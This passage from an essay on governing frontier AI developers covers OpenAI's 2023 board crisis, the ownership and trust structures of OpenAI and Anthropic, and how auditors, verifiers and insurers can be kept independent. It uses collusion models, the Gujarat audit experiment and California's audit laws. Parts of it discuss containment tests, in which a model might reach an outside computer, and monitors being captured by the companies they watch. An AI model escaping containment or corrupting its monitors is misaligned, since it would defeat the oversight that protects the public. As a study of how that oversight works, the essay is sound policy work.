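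Access is probably the most valuable of the four, because the fund's experts could use it to check whether the company was complying with the other three. The contract should state that access continues after the company goes public. Otherwise the fund may lose it just when shares become easy to sell and the other early investors start selling.

### OpenAI in November 2023

Formal rights may not decide the outcome of a serious dispute. In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. Investors had no say in who sat on it, and Microsoft had no seat despite having committed about $13 billion.

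On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this without anyone else's consent. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.

Microsoft and other investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a letter to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it too. Many employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since they expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed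 him left the board. Microsoft received an observer seat, which it gave up in 2024.

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. Although Microsoft had no vote, it supplied the computers that OpenAI used, and its offer to hire everyone who left made the employees' threat to quit believable.

The crisis at OpenAI is weaker evidence about safety than about power. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded in 2024 that the board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so the board could not know how well they worked. The new board cited the review in response. If Toner is right, even directors with full formal rights to information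 could not see the work they were supposed to oversee.

Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, also had a formal role in its safety work through a joint board that reviewed powerful models before release. In 2024 Microsoft acknowledged that it had itself tried an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine before the board had reviewed the test.

### Who controls OpenAI now

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have transferred control from the nonprofit to the business. Weiss recounts in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that in April 2025 a group including three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it. OpenAI changed the plan and completed a different restructuring that October.

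The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors of the business, OpenAI Group. OpenAI said at the time that the foundation owned about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. Later fundraising will have reduced these percentages. OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that on questions of safety and security, directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model.

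On paper, OpenAI has a monitor whose powers to halt a release don't depend on profit. However, most of the foundation's directors have also sat on the board of the business. This overlap helps them stay informed, but they are less likely to question a decision they already approved in their other role.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so accident victims can't. In a private company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to sue. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so a listing lets thousands more investors sue. They would probably lose, because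 directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and do not choose something no sensible person would approve.

### Who controls Anthropic now

Anthropic decided that this legal form was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but makes them accountable only to shareholders. The company created a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic described the trust and four other kinds of owner on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to list its shares.

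| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% in general shareholder votes, including elections for the other directors | None |
| A | Public investors, and others including the founders | One vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
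| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Anthropic investors who know most about AI systems have no votes. The non-voting Class N shares go mainly to business partners, and Amazon has also agreed to keep its stake below 12%, according to Rijo. These limits protect Anthropic from a takeover by its suppliers, but they also keep the investors from voting out a director who neglects safety. The investors instead influence the company through contracts for chips and cloud computing.

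At the listing, other investors lost the right to fill a board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the earlier board, which had seven seats. The trust filled four, ordinary shareholders two, and investors with preferred shares one, which went to Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Now the founders can outvote all other shareholders in elections for every seat that the trust doesn't fill. Class A shareholders together have 49.9% of the votes, and the founders vote among themselves on how to cast the other 50.1% (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). The Legal 500 found no founders' voting share in the first draft of the prospectus, and Anthropic added it later.

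The trust has a right to information similar to the fund's notice clause. According to loops, Anthropic's pre-listing charter required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then try to prevent the transfer through the directors they had appointed. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also says the trust can stop company decisions.

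Critics doubt that the trust's power is secure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not assess the trust without knowing these thresholds, among other things. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement as an exhibit. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust.

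The trust's majority on the board may also depend on the founders. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written summary of a CTV News report, reports that the trust elects three directors, shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates a seventh. The board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to the seventh. Such a summary is a poor source for a legal detail, but it is consistent with better sources. Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors, which leaves room for an exception. Reuters reported, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, would sit on the nominating committee.

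The trust comes close to the neutral board that Blair and Stout had in mind, but the theory of delegated monitoring shows a weakness. The trustees own no shares, so they have no financial reason to put the owners' losses ahead of a stranger's. But unlike Holmström and Tirole's monitor, they also lose no money if they are lazy. Only their reputations and consciences motivate them, and outsiders cannot easily tell how hard they work.

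### What a listing makes public

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and sold its shares within four weeks. It raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to NTV. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. By early December it planned to list in 2027 but had not set a date, so investors could not read about its safety oversight in a public prospectus.

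Anthropic's prospectus identified who on the board is responsible for safety. According to KSL, the members of the safety and risk committee at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Investors can now ask these two people what they have checked, which is more than they could do at most private companies. This is useful only if the committee members have the time and expert help to do the job.

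Anthropic also acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News. Investors can learn from this that the danger exists, but not how often Anthropic has run short of time or what it did when that happened. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also found that Anthropic had promised to accept evaluators inside the company but would slow development only if its rivals did too.

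Prospectus rules are meant to protect people who buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus that would cover them. Someone would need to check such a document. American regulators review a company's financial claims before it can list. The Legal 500 compared Anthropic's seven drafts and found that the company had removed a claim about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and replaced a projected figure for revenue per employee with one based on past results. The edits suggest that regulators prompted these changes, though their letters were not yet public. A safety prospectus would probably lack this kind of correction, because there are no agreed definitions that a regulator could use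 to challenge a claim that a test was "rigorous".

When a company lists its shares, buyers can sue if the prospectus misleads them about something important, and the directors and banks that took part may be liable as well as the company. This should discourage outright lies about safety tests, but it may also encourage lawyers to replace specific statements with a long list of things that could go wrong.

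A planned listing can also put managers under pressure before it happens. In December 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would soon be public and that its business figures would get more scrutiny. He wanted most projects to show results within about six months, according to reports that NTV summarised. OpenAI was then about 20% behind its internal revenue target for the quarter. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reported that, only weeks earlier, Brockman had said he had never felt more confident in what the company was doing. The memo doesn't show that OpenAI cut any safety work, but a rule that favours results within six months is bad for work that aims to prevent incidents, because its success is hard to see.

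### Do mission-minded outsiders have leverage?

Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that arrangements like these can protect the public. He examines companies that give power to outsiders with no financial interest, limit their owners' profits, or choose an unusual legal form. He sets two conditions for such a structure. It must change the company's decisions on safety and ethics, and it must not drive away so much money and talent that society loses more than it gains. He thinks the best-known versions struggle to meet either condition.

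His first objection is that investors, suppliers and founders have leverage over a developer because they control the money, computing power and knowledge it needs. Even outsiders who care only about the public may give in to them if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's directors faced much the same choice in November 2023.

But the strength of this pressure varies. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, can survive an investor's anger more easily than OpenAI could in 2023, and its directors could refuse a release without worrying about next month's payroll. They would have less freedom with suppliers, because Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and its cash would cover about a sixth of that. Cash also wouldn't stop staff from leaving. Anthropic's employees lose their Class E voting shares if they join a competitor, according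 to Rijo, but those shares pay nothing, so losing them is unlikely to deter anyone who has decided to go.

Weiss's second objection is that good intentions don't make a director competent. He distinguishes conflict, where a manager knows about a danger but puts something else first, from incompetence, where she doesn't recognise the danger. An outside director may have fewer conflicts than a founder but also know less about the product. On Anthropic's safety committee, for example, neither member made his career in AI research, though one, a drug company's chief executive, knows a good deal about testing a product in stages before release. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

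This objection seems right about directors who work alone. It is weaker if they can hire people who understand containment and tests for dangerous abilities. A director on an audit committee relies on someone else to count the company's inventory. She needs to appoint a capable person, read the report, and act on bad news. Anthropic's trustees and directors could do the same for safety, but they would then have to ask whether the people they hired were independent of the company.

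Weiss also doubts that limits on profit make owners more careful. OpenAI capped what investors could earn until its restructuring. He points out that large technology companies often invest to win customers for their cloud services or to get early access to a model, and a cap on dividends and share gains doesn't limit those benefits. Owners with capped gains may also refuse to give up income today for a safer and more valuable company later.

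The early release example suggests that a cap can still help against one kind of recklessness. The owners wanted the release because it raised their chance of winning a $400 billion market by one percentage point, which outweighed an equal rise in the chance of losing their $100 billion company. If a cap limited their gain from the new market to $50 billion, they would vote against the release. But an investor with a small stake in the developer would still favour it if she also expected to sell the developer $100 billion of profitable cloud services after a win. Weiss's point about other ways to profit is therefore stronger than his general doubt about caps.

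Anthropic's public listing, which came after Weiss wrote, is evidence against his claim about cost. The company sold the public $81 billion of shares that gave their holders little power because of a trust, a founders' majority and a legal duty to consider outsiders. Weiss's claim is about what most AI startups could afford, and a less successful company might not have found buyers on those terms. But the listing does show that a leading developer can limit shareholder control and still raise money.

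The opposite worry is that guardians could become too powerful. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that their votes don't depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Shareholders would bear the cost of a foolish decision to withdraw a safe model, and could not simply vote out the directors responsible. A large majority of shareholders can amend the trust, which limits this danger but could also let them remove the trustees for a wise but expensive decision. No voting threshold can ensure that shareholders use this power only against foolish decisions, since they may know as little as anyone about whether the model was safe.

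### What investors have done so far

The broadest study of investors' views is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), which drew on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. The participants discussed what they could achieve, what actions they could take, and what help they would need. Investors who attend a roundtable on AI are probably more interested in it than the average investor, so the study is better evidence of what willing investors think than of what most investors think.

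Most participants in the Oxford study worked in stewardship teams, which vote shares and talk to the managers of listed companies. These teams could raise general questions about AI with companies that use it, or with large listed companies that also develop it. They had no vote at OpenAI or Anthropic, the two developers that have since caused the most concern about containment, because both were still private when the study came out in April 2026. The study is therefore mainly about AI governance in general.

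Frontier safety has received less attention. New York City's comptroller raised it when he asked Anthropic to postpone its listing, but Anthropic went ahead. SOC Investment Group's proposals are about revenue. The contracts with Google and Amazon, which involve far more money than the city's funds had at stake, reward revenue and computing capacity. Investors with the most bargaining power seem to have used it mainly for commercial purposes, at least in the terms Anthropic has made public.

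Pension funds will now be able to vote on proposals at Anthropic itself, but the founders' share will make support among other shareholders look lower than it is. If a fund proposed an annual report on containment failures, and two-fifths of Class A votes supported it but the founders opposed it, the official result would be about 20% in favour. Even if every Class A vote supported it, the proposal would fail by 49.9% to 50.1%. Outside shareholders could win only if the founders agreed with them or couldn't agree among themselves. In a deadlock, the votes from the founders' share are split in the same proportion as everyone else's, according to The Legal 500.

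## Independence: who chooses and pays the monitor

Outside shareholders who can't win a vote at Anthropic could still learn something from an inspector the company lets in. But a clean report should reassure them about containment only if the inspector was free to report problems. That freedom depends mostly on who selects, pays, and can dismiss the inspector, and on who loses money if the inspector is wrong.

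### Four tests of independence

A surveyor has good reason to overlook an unsealed wall if the builder chooses him, pays him, and can hire someone else for the next job. The homeowner then pays for the leak. The same four questions apply to any body that might monitor an AI developer: who chooses it, who pays it, who can replace it, and who bears the loss if it overlooks a problem.

| Monitor | Who selects it | Who pays it | Who can dismiss it | Who loses if it is wrong |
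|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer | Mostly outsiders, though the auditor risks lawsuits and its reputation |
| Licensed verifier | The developer, from those the state has licensed | The developer | The developer, and the state can withdraw the licence | Mostly outsiders, though the verifier risks its licence |
| Insurer | The developer, from those willing to cover it | The developer, through its premium | The developer, if another insurer will take it | The insurer up to the policy's limit, and outsiders beyond it |
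| Rating firm | The developer, unless the firm publishes grades uninvited | The developer or subscribing investors | Whoever pays | Investors who relied on the grade, though the firm risks its reputation |

An ordinary auditor fails all four tests. A licensed verifier does slightly better, because the state can also remove it. The developer selects, pays and can dismiss an insurer just as it can an auditor, but the insurer has its own money at stake. If the developer switches to a lax insurer, that insurer bears the losses its leniency causes, at least up to the policy's limit, whereas a lax auditor would collect the same fee and leave the losses to others.

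Credit rating firms show what can go wrong when the monitored party chooses and pays its monitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage bonds chose and paid the firms that rated those bonds. A bank could ask several firms for provisional ratings and hire the one that gave the highest. Investors could pay for ratings instead, as they did until the 1970s, but subscribers can share ratings for free, so each investor would prefer that someone else subscribe.

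A developer can also reward a monitor with access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even an evaluator that took no money would feel this pressure, since it can't evaluate a company that stops giving it access.

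### Bribes and rewards

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) sets out the theory of collusion between a monitor and the person she watches. An owner employs a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job was easier than the worker claims. She can't forge proof, but she can hide it and say she found nothing. The worker will pay her to do so if the proof would cut his wages. The owner can prevent this by paying her at least as much for reporting the proof as the worker would pay her to hide it.

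Suppose a verifier discovers that a model has failed a containment test. Reporting the failure would force the developer to delay a release and lose $50 million, so the developer would pay up to that much for the verifier's silence. It can't hand over cash, so it offers the verifier an overpriced consulting contract, and disguising the bribe this way wastes 60% of the money. The bribe is then worth at most $20 million to the verifier. Investors could outbid the developer by promising slightly more than $20 million for proof of a failure. If one audit in ten finds a failure, the promise would cost them about $2 million an audit.

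There are cheaper ways to keep the verifier honest. A ban on consulting work and on later jobs at the developer would make bribes harder to disguise. If disguising a bribe wasted 90% of the money, a reward of just over $5 million would be enough. Investors could also threaten to penalize the verifier for hiding a failure. If a second team would discover the failure one time in four, a penalty of $80 million would cancel out the $20 million bribe. But a small verifier might not have $80 million, and limited liability protects its owners from paying the rest.

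Tirole's assumption that the supervisor can't forge proof fits a containment test fairly well, because the model either reached an outside computer or did not. It fits less well when the verifier has to judge whether a test for dangerous abilities was hard enough. Large rewards for finding failures can therefore corrupt a monitor too. A verifier who would earn $20 million by finding a failure might call a borderline result a failure, or threaten to do so unless the developer paid.

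### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required many polluting plants to submit environmental audits by outside firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

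The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues picked 233 of them at random for the new system, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward or punish its auditor.
- A second team returned to a random fifth of the auditors' readings, often within weeks, and measured the pollution again.
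- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the second team's.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as they would if auditors wanted plants to pass without attracting attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

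The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The more honest reports mattered because the regulator read them and had the power to punish plants. The fall came mainly from the worst polluters, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its severest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations.

Two lessons carry over to AI developers. First, auditors misreported a physical quantity that anyone with the right instrument could check, so an auditor who depends on a developer's goodwill can even more easily slant a judgement about a test. Second, repeating a random fraction of the work can discipline people who would be too expensive to watch all the time. Repetition is in one respect easier for AI, because smoke disperses but a developer can keep the exact version of a model that an auditor tested,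 and a second team can run the same tests on it months later.

Other features are harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough qualified auditors to assign them at random. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and if only three organizations could examine them properly, each developer would soon know all three well. The second team in Gujarat also had a clear measure of accuracy, the difference between two readings, but two competent teams might disagree about a sandbox without either being careless. Finally, the experiment tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses as a package, so it doesn't show which one a government should choose if it could adopt only one.

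### Paying auditors for vigilance

The bonus in Gujarat rewarded accuracy, whether the findings were good or bad. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain why a government should avoid paying AI auditors mainly for catching offenders.

In the model, an auditor chooses whether to invest in good tests. Before any government payment, an auditor with good tests loses 1 per audit, and one with poor tests breaks even. Only good tests ever detect unsafe work, and they don't always. The developer sees which kind of auditor it faces before deciding how to behave, but the government can't tell the two kinds apart. If the government pays every auditor the same amount, the payment gives none of them a reason to invest.

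Suppose instead that the government pays 3 for each unsafe developer an auditor catches. Some developers will work safely if they face a good auditor and unsafely if they face a poor one. A good auditor catches none of these developers, so it loses the 1 it spent on its tests. A poor auditor also catches none, but breaks even. Auditors earn less from tests that deter more unsafe work, so they stop paying for them. Bova calls these payments adversarial incentives.

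Under what Bova calls vigilant incentives, the government always pays the auditor unless it finds that the auditor missed unsafe work it should have caught. If the payment is 3, the good auditor now keeps 3 − 1 = 2. The poor auditor, whose developer works unsafely, keeps the 3 only if the government doesn't find out. If the government discovers such failures with probability d, the poor auditor expects 3(1 − d), and good tests pay better when d is more than one third. With a payment of g, the condition is

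d × g > 1

A government that rarely discovers missed failures must therefore offer large payments. The size of the payment, like the stake a monitor needs in Holmström and Tirole's model, depends on how much the monitor's effort changes what it receives.

Bova therefore warns that vigilant incentives work only if the government itself keeps a strong capacity to watch the market. They can also slow companies down when the risks turn out to be low. And the incentives had a weaker effect with around ten AI companies than with fifty, which is discouraging because the frontier has even fewer developers. Still, given uncertainty about the risks, private auditors in the model balanced safety against unnecessary delay better than a government that regulated the companies directly.

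### A proposal for auditing AI developers

Someone also has to decide what an auditor should examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the whole company, including its security, its decisions about risk and the models that only its own staff use. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

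The proposal describes four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves.

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- Level 2 requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's statements, and covers risks across the company.
- Level 3 is more demanding again, and isn't yet feasible.
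- Level 4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An investor who reads a clean report should therefore ask which level the audit met. Even at Level 2, an auditor could not rule out that a determined developer had hidden something important.

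Auditors would need access to the model's internals, records of its training, minutes of decisions, and staff. They would also see how the company divides its computing power, so they could check claims such as Anthropic's that 6% goes to safety work. The most sensitive material might go only to a few members of the audit team, who would read it on the company's premises.

Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version. A pension scheme with a small indirect stake would probably see only what the public sees. Each finding would also come with conditions and would lapse when those conditions no longer held, for example because the company had released a new model.

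To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms, so that a company can't seek out a lenient auditor. People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before working on audits. A new body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

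These rules deal better with selection and dismissal than with payment. The proposal calls for "urgently" exploring ways to make auditors depend less on the companies they audit, but it doesn't settle on one in its main recommendations. The experience in Gujarat suggests this gap is serious. Disclosure lets investors know that the developer pays the auditor, but it doesn't make the auditor less dependent on that money.

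Many of the people best able to judge a containment test have worked for a developer, and some may still own its shares, which would give them a conflict of interest. An auditor with $2 million of Anthropic stock would lose $200,000 if her report lowered the share price by 10%. Anthropic's listing makes this conflict easier to remove, because former employees can sell their shares on the market. Excluding everyone who has ever worked at a developer would be simpler, but might leave too few people to do the audits.

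Some contributors to the proposal work in a field that would grow if governments adopted it. They include people from METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers, and from the AI Underwriting Company. Their interest is not a reason to reject the argument, and people outside the field would know less about how audits work, but it is a reason to include people who don't sell audits in the body that audits the auditors.

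### Should insurers do the job instead?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, argues against letting developers select and pay licensed verifiers. It proposes that governments instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk has its own capital at stake.

Suppose, with the same invented odds as before, that a careful developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a careless one 3%. Each buys $10 billion of cover, all of which a disaster would use up. The insurer expects to pay out $100 million a year for the careful developer and $300 million for the careless one. If it mistakes the careless developer for a careful one, it undercharges by about $200 million a year, so it has good reason to spend $10 million on inspectors. A verifier paid a $5 million fee might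 make the same mistake and never lose anything.

The insurer can also use the premium to change the developer's conduct. A careless developer that could prove it had improved would save up to $200 million a year. The Institute for Law & AI points out that insurers want to reduce risks to attract customers with lower premiums and to limit claims on policies they have already sold. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that record how people drive.

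#### What the verifiers' defenders say

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must pay for this oversight, but the government holds the regulators to account. The case for private verifiers starts with their expertise. As AI Frontiers summarises it, they are closer to the technology than any public agency, and competition pushes them to keep their standards current.

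Competition could also push standards down if developers can choose the verifier that asks least of them. The state can withdraw the licence of a verifier that is too lenient and forbid developers to pay more for a good result, but neither safeguard is enough by itself. Suppose a verifier earns a profit of $5 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years unless it reports a serious failure. Even if its fee this year doesn't depend on the result, reporting a failure would cost it $25 million in future profits. If all its clients together are worth $60 million and it would lose them along with its licence, honesty is more profitable only if the state would catch a lenient report at least 42% of the time. A regulator might manage that if it repeated some of the verifier's tests, but probably not if it only read the verifier's reports.

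Andrew Freedman's organization Fathom has promoted licensed verifiers in several states. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom author, compares verification to a crash test of the product and distinguishes it from an audit of whether a company kept its word. Such tests could discover dangers that the developer had missed. But they reveal little about a developer's security and containment, so they can't replace checks on those.

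#### What insurance can't cover

Insurers would have very little past experience to learn from. Together, five developers with the odds above would have one disaster every seven to twenty years, and the technology would have changed completely by then. Smaller incidents would help an insurer estimate the risk of more small incidents, but might not help much with estimating the risk of catastrophes. Insurers also lack information about their customers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how the customers govern them, or whether the customers' claimed safeguards exist. It is about insuring companies that use AI, but an insurer would have the same difficulty with a developer that refused access.

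CSIS also doubts that having money at stake is enough to make insurers discipline companies. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without developing ways to verify their customers' security. An insurer can protect itself by charging everyone more, which does not reward careful developers.

Linked failures are another problem. A car insurer can pay for one crash out of thousands of drivers' premiums, but if the same flaw caused disasters at three AI developers in one year, their insurer would owe $30 billion. It would need to hold that much capital or persuade reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to take most of the risk.

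Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would have to forbid such exclusions in their policies, and some insurers might then refuse to cover them at all. Investors could learn something about the risk from a refusal, but the developer would be left without a monitor.

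Finally, every policy has a limit, and an insurer that monitors well for harm up to that limit has no financial reason to care about harm beyond it. In the earlier example, a safety step cost the $100 billion developer $1 billion. It cut by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would wipe out the company's value and do $1,000 billion of harm to others, a total loss of $1,100 billion. An insurer that had promised to pay at most $10 billion would save $100 million from the step and could reduce the premium by that much, which would persuade owners who were otherwise indifferent. If the step cost $1.2 billion, the discount would be too small to persuade them, even though the step would still be worth 1% of the total loss, or $11 billion, to society.

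Developers might insure one another. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make each developer bear part of the cost of its rivals' catastrophes. It suggests they might respond by forming a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. Developers understand each other's work better than any insurance company does, and would have a reason to watch their rivals closely. But they would also have to open their security arrangements to those rivals, and a flaw they all shared could bankrupt the insurer when they all needed it.

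Verifiers and insurers can work together. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* quotes the view that mandatory audits would let insurers write clearer policies, because someone would have verified the risk. If the insurer chose and paid the verifier, the verifier would have a reason to please a company that loses money when an audit is wrong, and no reason to please the developer. This seems better than either arrangement alone for accidents that the policy covers in full. A public body would still have to set the standard for larger accidents, because the insurer would accept too little safety.

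### What the law requires

American lawmakers have mostly favoured verifiers and auditors.

| Law or bill | Must the developer use an outside monitor? | Who chooses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large developers must have a yearly audit of their compliance with the act | The developer |
| Federal FRONTIER Act bill | Yes, the largest developers would have to | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
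| Connecticut's pilot | No | The developer, from up to five approved verifiers |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer |

Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to AI Frontiers, verifiers would audit developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already enacted its pilot. A certificate from one of its verifiers would help a company in a lawsuit but would not fully protect it.

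Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the official record in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers says that the bill failed, but its essay appeared before the legislature passed an amended version on 30 August. The essay describes a very different earlier version, which would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body. In the original bill, the state's attorney general would have appointed these bodies for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025).

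The final law contains no such shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and to decide when to suspend or remove one, for example because of a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. It doesn't require any developer to hire one. The company being assessed may pay its verifier market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the verifier must be free of the company's control.

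The law requires a verifier to report each year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but not to publish what it found at any developer. An investor could therefore learn from these reports whether a verifier seems competent, but not whether OpenAI passed. The working groups that help develop the standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know which tests are feasible but whose employers would benefit from easy ones.

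AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates auditors who check compliance with state law. From 2029, they must register before selling such audits. A registered auditor can't have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, or negotiate for a job at the company during the audit. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job there for twelve months afterwards. The final summary includes no such ban, which leaves room for the kind of delayed reward that Tirole warns about.

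The two laws may still be useful to investors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises them to ask whether a company has commissioned an audit, what the audit found and how the company responded. If most developers volunteered for audits, a refusal would become a warning sign. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it feared that California would create standards that conflicted with national and international ones.

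Newsom soon brought forward the deadlines for the verifiers' criteria, to May 2027, and the auditors' registry, to December 2027, in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He also asked for advice on making large developers host verifiers on site. The resulting recommendations, which his office released in November 2026, would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Verifiers would need a state licence and have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

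One recommendation, reported by CalMatters, addresses the central problem in Gujarat. California would consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer hired their own. This would solve the selection problem and make auditors harder to dismiss, though they might still worry about payment unless the money also came through the state. Investors would also have one body to hold responsible for a bad appointment. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, none of the recommendations was law when the legislature prepared to return on 7 December.

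### Promises to let outsiders in

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could break its promise by dismissing a critical auditor without violating any law.

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. METR's three weeks inside Anthropic showed how much evaluators can discover this way, but neither promise gives outsiders the power to choose the evaluators or keep them there after an awkward finding. Anthropic could protect its evaluators cheaply by letting another body appoint them for a fixed term, with the whole fee paid in advance.

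## When the developer builds the system, the tests and the records

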